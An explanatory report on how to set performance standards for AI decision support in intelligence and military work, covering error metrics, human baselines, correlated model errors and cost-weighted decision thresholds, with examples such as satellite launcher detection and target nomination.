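# Setting Performance Standards for AI Decision Support in Intelligence and Military Analysis

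## What AI decision support does and what a performance standard specifies

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to find, sort or interpret information, or to recommend a course of action, while a person formally makes the decision. Intelligence agencies run these systems on satellite images, intercepted calls and foreign-language documents. Armed forces also use them to propose targets and compare plans. A performance standard is the measured level a system must reach, on stated tasks and under stated conditions, before analysts or commanders may use it for a stated purpose. All of these systems make mistakes, so whoever sets the standard must decide how many mistakes of each kind are tolerable.

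*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Developers have since moved towards machine learning, in which a program derives its patterns from examples. Much of the demand comes from the volume of data to be analysed. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, estimated that it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next twenty years. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, cites that estimate. It also cites a 2019 complaint from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that too many AI projects start without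 metrics that would show whether the investment is on track.

### The intelligence cycle and four functions

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, defines intelligence analysis as trying to find things out about the world to decide what to do next. Officials usually describe the work as a cycle. *How the IC Works*, the US intelligence community's public account of itself, lists six steps. In planning, policymakers set the questions that matter. Collection gathers the raw material, processing puts it into a form that analysts can use, and analysis turns it into judgements. Dissemination carries those judgements to decision-makers, and evaluation checks whether they were relevant, accurate, unbiased and on time. CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps, leaving out evaluation. In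 practice, agencies skip steps, and an urgent raw report may go straight to a policymaker. The cycle still helps identify who uses a system's output next, and therefore what happens if the output is wrong.

Ish and colleagues sort AI systems on that basis, into four functions.

Evaluation support helps managers judge the intelligence process itself. For example, a program might score finished reports for objectivity, or sort reports by national priority and track which priorities get too little coverage. Errors in these evaluations can distort decisions about which programmes to expand and whom to promote.

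Automated analysis transforms or enriches data without human supervision, for example when a tool transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted calls. A reader who does not know the original language must rely on the summary, so a mistranslation can go unnoticed and distort the agency's understanding of events.

Information prioritization directs an analyst's attention. Examples include a recommender that flags new reports based on the analyst's earlier interests and an alarm for computer network intrusions. A bad flag wastes the analyst's time, and failing to flag an important report may leave it unread.

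Collection support guides the gathering of new material. A system might use intercepted signals to decide where to point a camera, for instance to find or follow a vehicle. No sensor can cover every location, so an error wastes sensor time.

Sorting the functions this way matters for standards because some are much easier to measure than others. Prioritization and collection systems use analyst or sensor time, so an evaluator can measure how much useful material each hour yields. Ish and colleagues found no comparable measure for evaluation support and automated analysis, other than working out how much the intelligence contributed to national security. They suggest holding reports written entirely by machines to the standards that agencies already apply to human analysts.

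One product can also perform several functions. Ish and colleagues separate the functions of an imaginary digital assistant. In a single morning briefing, it gives an analyst the historical frequency of no-confidence votes in comparable countries (automated analysis), points her to a new restricted report (prioritization) and shows her that her own accuracy rating has dropped to 47 percent (evaluation support). A single score for the assistant would be nearly meaningless, so each of the three outputs needs its own test.

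### Military uses beyond intelligence

Armed forces use the same software more extensively in planning and action. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six functions of a military decision support system. The system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common picture of the situation, and connects directly to other military systems.

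Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, without great success. By 2022, according to CSET, 20 people were using it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who said that the number of users across the US forces rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. One of them credited Maven with helping the military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, in the conflict with Iran. These figures measure use and speed, not how often the targets were the right ones, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes that Maven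 made targeting more accurate.

Target nomination means proposing a person, vehicle or building for attack, for someone else to approve. In US air planning, developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour cycle and produces a ranked list. Staffs have lately built that list in spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent with one another, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using AI to keep the data consistent. Israel's Lavender system plays a much larger part in judging whom to nominate. Wood and colleagues, relying on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, write that Lavender combines phone records, messaging data, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by that score.

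Wood and colleagues conclude that "AI" is too broad a term for useful debate about benefits and risks. It is also too broad for setting standards. They observe that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets may make the same mistakes equally often, and that the difference lies in how people use the output. A given error rate might therefore be acceptable for one use of a program but not for another.

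Military staffs can also use AI to draft courses of action, the alternative plans they present to a commander. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system and human planners each drafted courses of action within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence) that scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, leaves target selection to commanders. It promises rigorous testing but does not specify the level of performance the agents must reach.

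Defence personnel also use general-purpose chatbots. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), reports that more than 1.6 million of them used its GenAI.mil platform in the first six months. The platform opened with Google's Gemini, and Lopez reports the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. These chatbots have no fixed task. The same officer may use one to summarise a regulation and then to draft a plan, and a test of how well it summarises is little help in judging how well it drafts plans.

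### Four outcomes and the basic metrics

Many of these jobs reduce to a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an image contains a missile launcher or whether a report is worth reading. A case that really has the feature is a positive, and any other case is a negative. The system either flags the case or passes over it, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a system that searches 10,000 satellite images, 100 of which show a launcher.

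| | System flags the image | System passes over it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher present | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No launcher | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real positives that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real positives, here 90 of 585, or about 15 percent. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are real positives, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent.

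Precision is low because empty images outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false flags. If launchers appeared in 2,000 of the 10,000 images and the system's recall and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 1,800 launchers and 400 empty images, and precision would be 82 percent. A precision figure from a test set with an unrealistic base rate is therefore a poor guide to the precision analysts will see at work.

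Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is more misleading when positives are rare. The system in the table is about 95 percent accurate, while a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate but miss every launcher. Ish and colleagues give the example of a missile warning system on a base that is seldom attacked, where long periods of correctly giving no warning can hide poor performance during an attack.

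Recall (success on positives) and specificity (success on negatives) can vary independently, so a full description needs at least two numbers. A system that beats another on both is the better classifier, but if it has higher recall and lower specificity, the choice depends on which error is worse. Many systems score each item and flag those above a decision threshold, which operators can adjust to trade one measure for the other. Ish and colleagues imagine an email filter that gives a crude fraud attempt 0.99 and a sophisticated one 0.55. With the threshold at 0.5 the filter catches both, and at 0.6 it misses the sophisticated one. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce specificity, so a recall figure is of little use without the threshold at which it was measured.

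Systems that state probabilities also need a check of their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated system gives each of a large number of events a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them happen.

### Performance and effectiveness

All of these metrics concern performance, which is how well a system does its narrow task. Effectiveness is how much the system helps the mission. In Ish and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, performance is how often the vision software recognises a stop sign, and effectiveness concerns how often the car fails to stop at one. In intelligence, a system can easily perform well without being effective. It might find launchers very well but achieve little because the analysts have no time to open the images it flags.

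Effectiveness is also much harder to measure. Ish and colleagues report that ODNI has judged collection programmes partly by counting how often finished intelligence products cite their reports. The count is consistent and easy to produce, but it only shows whether analysts found the reports useful, not whether anyone became safer. Dstl had similar trouble measuring effectiveness through experiments. Its scientists can record whether analysts' answers are right, how fast they work, what they say, their heart rate and how demanding they find the task, but they found such experiments less helpful than they had hoped. Few military staff are free to take part in controlled trials, and after a real decision nobody can observe what a different one would have led to. For now, most standards will probably have to set a level of performance and rely more on argument than on measurement to link it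 to the mission.

### The parts of a standard

A complete standard names a task, the conditions, a metric, a required level, a comparison and the person who approves the use. An invented example might read: "The software may sort daytime satellite images of one region for analysts to check if it meets three requirements on 5,000 recent images from that region. It must find at least 95 percent of the launchers, leave at least 90 percent of the images without launchers unflagged, and find no fewer launchers than the analysts who now do the work. The head of the imagery branch approves the use and reviews it every six months."

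The task has to be narrow enough to test. In its review of proposed military uses, CSET puts scope first among its concerns and warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have answers someone can check, from mysteries, about which analysts can only make predictions. The location of the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, while a country's foreign policy ten years from now is a mystery. Recall and specificity suit puzzles. For mysteries, evaluators can score probabilities once events have played out, or judge the quality of the reasoning.

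Conditions are the circumstances in which the measured result should hold. Test data must resemble the data the system will handle in use and exclude its training examples, on which it will do better than on new ones. Representative data can be hard to get. Few people volunteer their private email, so researchers who test spam filters have relied on messages that a legal investigation of the energy company Enron made public. An adversary can also deliberately change the conditions after the test, for example by fielding a new model of tank.

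Buyers should choose the metric before engineers build the system, because the engineers will optimise for whatever metric the buyer names. Ish and colleagues compare this to buying a vehicle for towing, where the buyer specifies the load it must tow.

The level is a number with a margin of error. In an example from Ish and colleagues, a system labels 72 of 100 test images correctly, and the statistical range for its true accuracy runs from 62.5 to 80 percent. That test could not show whether the system met a 70 percent standard. Rare targets increase the uncertainty. At a base rate of 1 percent, the 5,000 images in the invented standard would contain only about 50 launchers, so missing three instead of two would turn a pass into a failure. The chance of error also grows with the number of things tested. If a system identifies ten types of tank, and each accuracy figure has a 95 percent chance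 of lying within its stated range, the chance that at least one lies outside can be as high as 40 percent.

The comparison fixes what the number has to beat. Four are on offer:

- The analysts who now do the task. Their measured performance under comparable conditions is the human baseline, and a rule that the system must at least match it demands human-equivalent performance. Ish and colleagues accept this as a reasonable minimum when software takes over an existing task, though they think it applies less widely than it first appears to.
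- The whole existing process, including second reviews, appeals and the material that nobody has time to examine.
- An absolute error limit, such as no more than one missed launcher in fifty, whatever people can manage.
- The human-machine team, meaning the joint result of the person and the system. CSET recommends looking at the two as a single system within a given context.

Finally, someone with the authority must approve the stated use, accept the errors that remain, and withdraw approval when conditions change. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system, with qualified operators and regular recertification of units. This may be hard to keep up at the present pace of deployment. By CDAO's count, GenAI.mil users deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the platform's first six months. A defence intelligence security official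 quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge.

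## Why matching human analysts is an incomplete standard

Human-equivalent performance is the easiest comparison for an agency to defend in a standard. Where people already do the task, the agency can measure their performance and require the software to do at least as well. It does not have to decide how many wasted analyst hours a missed launcher is worth, which is close to impossible in intelligence work. It has already accepted the errors of its existing process by using it. Ish and colleagues reason that if a program takes over the same work and errs no more often, the agency carries the same risks as before, even if it never knew exactly how large they were.

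The baseline also works on tasks with no agreed right answer, such as scoring a report for objectivity. Ish and colleagues suggest asking whether the system predicts the reviewers' majority opinion at least as well as the average reviewer does. If the average reviewer sides with the majority on 85 percent of reports, so must the system. (This rewards conformity, and a system that copies a prejudice most reviewers share will do well.)

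Regulators of self-driving cars have settled on much the same idea. UN News (2026) reports that a new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles, proposes a similar standard, partly because a common international baseline lets developers use the same assessment methods in many countries.

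So the human baseline is a sensible place to start. Most of Ish and colleagues' reservations about it concern what comparing error rates leaves out.

### What equal error rates leave out

Matching human analysts is a minimum standard, and a system that meets it may be very valuable or worthless. For example, two programs might both find launchers exactly as well as analysts do, but one frees forty hours of analyst time a week while the other frees none because analysts distrust it and recheck every image. Both meet the standard, so it would not help a manager with money for only one decide which to fund.

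Requiring a program only to match human analysts also overlooks what is lost when people stop doing a task themselves. Ish and colleagues note that people who do a task by hand pick up knowledge they can use elsewhere. An analyst who has counted ships in one harbour for a year knows what an ordinary week there looks like. She does not gain that knowledge when a program does the counting, even if it is just as accurate. And if the present process is poor, a program that only matches it will be no better. Agencies often cannot tell how poor the process is because they do not know how accurate their analysts are when scored.

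"At least as good as people" is also ambiguous, because there are two kinds of error. The invented figures below compare a group of analysts with one system at four decision thresholds. All of them examine 10,000 images, 100 of which show a launcher.

| | Recall | Specificity | Launchers missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 80% | 90% | 20 | 990 |
| System, threshold 0.3 | 92% | 91% | 8 | 891 |
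| System, threshold 0.5 | 86% | 95% | 14 | 495 |
| System, threshold 0.7 | 81% | 98% | 19 | 198 |
| System, threshold 0.9 | 70% | 99.5% | 30 | about 50 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system misses ten more launchers than the analysts do and raises about 940 fewer false flags. It fails the strong reading of "better than human", which demands better recall and better specificity. Yet an agency short of analysts might prefer it, if false flags now take up time its analysts would spend following up real finds. Ish and colleagues make the general point that a system can equal or beat people overall without beating them on both counts, once an agency allows for which errors matter more. Because the strong reading accepts only systems that are better however the errors are weighted, it rejects some that would help.

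The system beats the analysts on both measures at the other three thresholds, so the human baseline can't be used to choose among them. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 removes 693 false flags but adds 11 missed launchers. To pick a setting, the agency has to weigh the harm of a missed launcher against the harm of a false flag, a judgement that the human baseline seemed to make unnecessary.

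Analysts and a system can also make the same number of errors on different items. Ish and colleagues imagine people who often miss vehicles in poor light and a machine that often misses them in crowded scenes. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them in crowded streets and the rest in open country. Analysts find 90 percent in both settings. The system finds 94 percent in open country but only 54 percent in crowded streets. Its overall recall is also 90 percent, but it misses 46 vehicles in the crowded streets, while the analysts miss 10. If mistakes there would put civilians at risk, the system's performance is far from equivalent to the analysts'.

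An agency that knows how much more one class of image matters than another can weight the results accordingly. Ish and colleagues expect that agencies usually will not know this, in which case the only safe rule is to require the system to match people in every important class separately. This test is harder still, and it requires enough images in each class to measure performance. It also requires class definitions that two testers would apply the same way, such as "more than twenty vehicles in the frame" instead of "crowded".

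Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that machine-learning models can match or beat people on average and still fail in ways that look senseless to a person, because the models learn which outputs are statistically likely. In one example, a language model is told that a surgeon is a boy's father and asked how the surgeon is related to the boy. It answers that the surgeon is his mother, which is the answer to a well-known riddle with almost the same wording. The model's training data included many versions of that riddle. A supervisor can often guess where a tired colleague will make mistakes, but would have had trouble predicting this one.

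Stadelmann and colleagues also show how much the error rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose an inspection model is right on 95 percent of images, each item takes 30 images to inspect, and one wrong image makes the verdict on the item wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent, though in practice errors may cluster. A person who looks over the whole item at once may err much less often, even if she is no better than the model on single images. The comparison with people therefore has to use the unit on which someone will act.

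### When the volume of work changes

An AI that matches analysts' error rate keeps the risk constant only if the amount of work stays the same, and agencies mostly want AI in order to do more. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". An agency that can run a search in an hour will run a lot more searches, so it will make more errors even if the error rate stays the same.

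Ish and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an office that reviews intelligence products for objectivity. A low mark harms the career of the analyst who wrote the product, though the analyst can appeal. To use invented numbers, suppose the reviewers check a random 1,000 of 20,000 products each year and wrongly flag 2 percent, or about 20. An AI system with the same error rate that checked all 20,000 would wrongly flag about 400, so twenty times as many analysts would face an unjust mark.

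Appeals reduce the harm but do not remove it. If the appeals office corrects nine in ten wrong flags, the number left uncorrected still rises from 2 to 40 a year, and the office must hear twenty times as many cases. Unless the office grows, it will presumably hear them late or badly. To keep wrong flags at 20 a year, the system would need a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, one-twentieth of the human rate.

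With the same recall as the reviewers, the system's larger review also catches about twenty times as many products that really are slanted. The agency might decide that the tradeoff is worthwhile, but parity with the reviewers doesn't show that it is. The result is worse if the reviewers chose their 1,000 products because readers had complained about them. The remaining 19,000 would then contain a smaller share of slanted work, and a larger share of the system's flags would be wrong.

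The same arithmetic applies to target nomination. A staff that proposes 50 targets a day with a 4 percent error rate proposes two wrong targets. If software proposes 500 a day at the same error rate, 20 will be wrong, and the officers who approve the list will have a tenth of the time to review each target unless the agency adds officers. A standard for either use therefore needs to limit the total number of errors in a given period and require the agency to reassess the system before expanding its workload.

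In the most extreme cases, people have never done the task at the relevant scale. According to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took in 70,000 new data points a second in 2023. Looking at each one for one second would require 70,000 people working at all times.

An evaluator could still measure analysts' error rate on a small sample and require the software to match it, but that standard could be far too weak. Seventy thousand items a second is about six billion a day, and a 2 percent false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging about 120 million of them.

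The standard could also be too strict, because most of the material the software processes would otherwise go unread. For systems that choose what an analyst reads, Ish and colleagues plot results against random selection, which is a fairer comparison. Suppose 20,000 reports arrive each week, 100 of them useful, and the analysts have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about five useful reports. If software picks the 1,000 and includes 60 useful ones, they will get twelve times as many. Someone who read all 20,000 might find 80, so the software falls short of human recall, but the analysts don't have time to read them all.

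### Which human to match

Even where people already do the task, someone has to choose which people the AI should be compared with. According to the British consultation, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, set out three possible standards for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but their views otherwise differed. The government favours the competent and careful driver, which it regards as a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

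An intelligence agency faces the same choice. Its average performance includes the analyst at the end of a night shift and the recruit in her first month. Ish and colleagues point out that error rates may differ between shifts because some people are better at the task than others. Suppose the day shift finds 90 percent of launchers, the night shift finds 70 percent, and both see equal numbers. A system that finds 80 percent at all hours matches the average, but it does better than the night shift and worse than the day shift. Writing about cars, RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly warns that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

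Researchers have chosen very different human baselines for testing AI systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That suits a study of general ability, but few people in such a sample could identify a missile launcher in a satellite image. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, uses an expert baseline instead. Its developers recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and took the best attempt on each.

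Comparing software with the best expert attempt at each task sets a high standard, which rises with every expert the tester recruits. If each expert independently has an 80 percent chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent with two experts and more than 99 percent with three. An agency that used this method would be requiring the software to outperform a group that always recognized which member was right. That could be appropriate where several analysts review each item and resolve their disagreements well.

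In most cases, the agency should compare the system with whoever would otherwise have handled the item, at the same hour and under the same workload. By that standard, the system in the example above would qualify for the night shift but not the day shift. Where the agency already disciplines people for carelessness, a careful and competent analyst is a better minimum standard, since it would be odd to accept an error rate from software that would get an analyst removed from her post. The agency should record which standard it chose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires any report that uses a human baseline to give the number of participants and their qualifications, because readers cannot otherwise tell what "expert" means. It also warns that small samples give noisy baselines.

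### Errors that every copy shares

A program can match each analyst's error rate and still leave an office worse off, because analysts who err independently can catch each other's misses. If two analysts each miss 10 percent of launchers, and miss them independently, they will both miss only 1 percent. Two copies of one program with the same 10 percent miss rate will tend to miss the same launchers, so the second copy adds almost nothing. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a version of this result that Kleinberg and Raghavan demonstrated in 2021, in which a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker separately but, because its failures are correlated, produce worse results overall than independent and less consistent evaluators.

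Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect with ten copies of a small language model, which bet against one another on the answers to factual questions. They estimated the number of independent forecasters to which a group is equivalent as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they coincide completely). The copies had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were worth 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. More copies hardly help, because at that correlation the formula can never exceed 1 / 0.70, or 1.43. Across models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which raises the figure for ten forecasters to about 2.2. The questions centre on popular misconceptions, so they may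 exaggerate how often models err together.

Buying from several companies is therefore only a partial remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that a count of providers may overstate a set of models' diversity. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others gives too much credit to weaker ones, because it marks an answer as correct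 when it makes the same mistake itself. An agency that checks one model's work with another could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

It is uncertain how much more AI models' errors overlap than people's do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now well behind the current ones, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions and the measure itself produces some correlation. Two forecasters who answered "30 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, however independently they worked. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that how much agreement counts as excessive depends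 on what one assumes independent models would do, and on the models and questions one selects. An agency can avoid most of this dispute by giving the same images to its analysts and to its proposed set of programs, then comparing the share of launchers that all the analysts missed with the share that all the programs missed.

Adversaries make shared errors more dangerous. Ish and colleagues claim that equal error rates mean equal risk, but only in a permissive environment, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. Machines can be hacked in ways that people cannot, although Ish and colleagues add that a pandemic would not disable a machine. If an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting hides a launcher from the software, he can put that netting on every launcher he owns, and every copy of the software will fail at the same time. The software could have 95 percent recall on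 last year's images and still have this weakness. People fall for deception too, but different analysts notice different oddities, and one of them may speak up. Where an adversary has a motive to interfere, the comparison with people should include a test in which a skilled team tries to fool both the software and the analysts.

### Whether a higher standard forgoes real gains

Most of these objections support requiring a system to outperform human analysts. A serious counterargument is that if a system already matches them, delaying its release to improve it also delays its benefits.

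The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, uses a model to compare 500 possible futures. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver, and the cars improve with use until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early release has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Early release saved more lives over the long run in every future, and in most it also saved more in the near term. Similarly, the British government asks self-driving cars to be only as safe as a careful and competent driver, because it expects a higher standard to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

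The argument depends on several features of road traffic. Deaths caused and deaths prevented are measured in the same unit. Crashes are visible, so developers learn from them and the cars improve. No enemy is studying the cars for weaknesses. Kalra also cautions that a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. She concludes that the right moment for release is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

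For some intelligence work, even matching human analysts is too strict a requirement. One example is the software that picks 1,000 of 20,000 weekly reports for analysts to read and finds 60 useful ones, where random reading finds five. If the agency withheld it for two years until it could find the 80 that a tireless human reader would, analysts would miss about 5,700 useful reports in the meantime. A bad pick wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. The agency can also estimate what the software misses by having analysts spend 100 of their 1,000 weekly readings on reports it passed over. Over a year, these would turn up roughly a dozen useful reports, enough for a rough estimate.

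The reply mostly fails for target nomination. Nobody can reverse a wrong strike or set it against hours saved. Often no one learns that the target was wrong, so using the system does not reliably improve it. Faster software also tends to raise the number of nominations, and the enemy has every reason to look for its blind spots. Delay can do harm too, if the slower human process lets real threats escape or leads to worse mistakes. But a commander who wants to use that harm as a reason for early release should have to show how large it is.

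## How unequal error costs determine the standard

Several decision thresholds can meet the human baseline, and to choose among them someone has to judge how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Even a rough judgement is enough to work out the threshold with a short calculation.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a system gives an image a well-calibrated probability p of showing a missile launcher. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct answers cost nothing. If the system flags the image, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing over the image has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than passing over when

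(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this threshold that also accounts for the costs of correct answers. Engineers can now apply it with standard tools such as scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. scikit-learn can tune a threshold to a table of costs, and its documentation cites Elkan's paper.

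The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the same detector can need very different thresholds for different jobs. Suppose an agency uses a launcher detector to pick images for analysts to check. If a false positive wastes a minute and the agency judges a miss to be 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. If a targeting staff uses the same detector to nominate launchers for attack, and judges hitting the wrong vehicle to be 10 times as bad as leaving a real launcher alone, its threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. An image with a 40 percent probability of showing a launcher would go to an analyst but stay off the target list. Elkan notes that standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 50 percent, which is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

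A threshold of 1 percent can be the best policy even though analysts will spend most of their time on images that show no launcher. In Elkan's example, a bank may likewise be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

The agency can use the same system for each job. Elkan recommends training on the data as they come, then applying the costs to the probabilities. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, a review of yes-or-no judgements in medicine and other fields, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) add that a user with several possible actions can set several thresholds on the same probability. The launcher detector might send an image to an analyst when the probability reaches 1 percent, redirect a drone for a second look at 20 percent and propose a target at 91 percent.

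Costs can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 percent if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs it $20 in customer annoyance if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment at about 2 percent. In targeting, a false positive does more harm when more civilians are nearby, so the threshold for identifying a truck as a target should be higher outside a school than in open desert.

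Mistakes are easy to make when writing down the costs. Elkan found one in the cost table for a published set of German loan applications. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two refusals must have the same cost. The table measured them from different starting points. A warning staff could make a similar mistake by giving a correct warning a benefit of 100 for averting an attack and also giving a miss a cost of 100 for failing to avert it. The averted harm would then count twice, and with a false alarm costing 1, the threshold would fall from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

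The rule also requires probabilities that are accurate where people use the system. Real positives are often scarce, so a developer might train a detector on a set in which half the images show launchers. A score of 90 percent then means odds of 9 to 1 when launchers and empty scenes are equally common. If only 1 image in 100 shows a launcher in the field, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. The image still deserves an analyst's attention, but it is far below the threshold for the target list. Elkan proves the general version of this correction, assuming that launchers and empty scenes otherwise look as they did in training, which is no longer true if an enemy changes its camouflage.

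Kaivanto and Steel (2019) reach a related conclusion in a philosophical debate about how far moral values should affect scientists' standards of evidence. They conclude that nobody can set such a threshold without information about base rates.

### Comparing an analyst with a system

The same reasoning can be used to decide whether a system is better than the person who now does the work. In this invented comparison, both examine 1,000 items, 10 of which are real positives.

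| | Recall | Specificity | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 80% | 95% | 2 | about 50 |
| AI system | 90% | 92% | 1 | about 79 |

The system avoids one miss but adds about 30 false positives, so it is better only if a miss is worse than about 30 false positives combined. If each false positive takes two minutes to dismiss, the agency spends an hour of work on one more real find, which will often be worthwhile. But if each one is a wrong entry on a target list, the same figures are a strong argument against the system.

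In general, for a base rate b, the break-even ratio is

((1 − b) / b) × (specificity lost / recall gained)

If one item in a hundred is a real positive, a miss must be more than 99 × (3/10), or 29.7, times as bad as a false alarm to justify using the system instead of the analyst. That threshold falls to 2.7 if one item in ten is a real positive, and rises to about 300 if one in a thousand is. An agency could reasonably use the system at a busy missile base and keep the analyst at a quiet one, even though the error rates are identical at both.

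The break-even ratio is also sensitive to measurement error. If the system's true recall is 85 percent instead of 90, the ratio doubles to about 59. A test with only ten real positives is too small to distinguish between those two recall rates.

The agency should try moving the system's threshold before arguing about costs. If the system can match the analyst's 95 percent specificity and still find more than 80 percent of the positives, the choice between them does not depend on the cost ratio.

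Many familiar metrics contain a cost ratio that nobody has discussed, so a vendor who reports only one of them in effect chooses the ratio for the buyer. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, and on that metric the analyst scores higher than the system, 94.9 percent to 92.0. On balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, the system scores higher, 91 percent to 87.5. Ish and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy gives correct answers more weight the rarer their class is. In this example, it counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false positive.

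Some official tests state their weights openly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs evaluations of speaker recognition software, which judges whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. For one challenge, NIST (2020) set the cost of each kind of error at 1 and assumed that the target speaker would be present in 5 percent of cases. The score is then

0.05 × miss rate + 0.95 × false alarm rate

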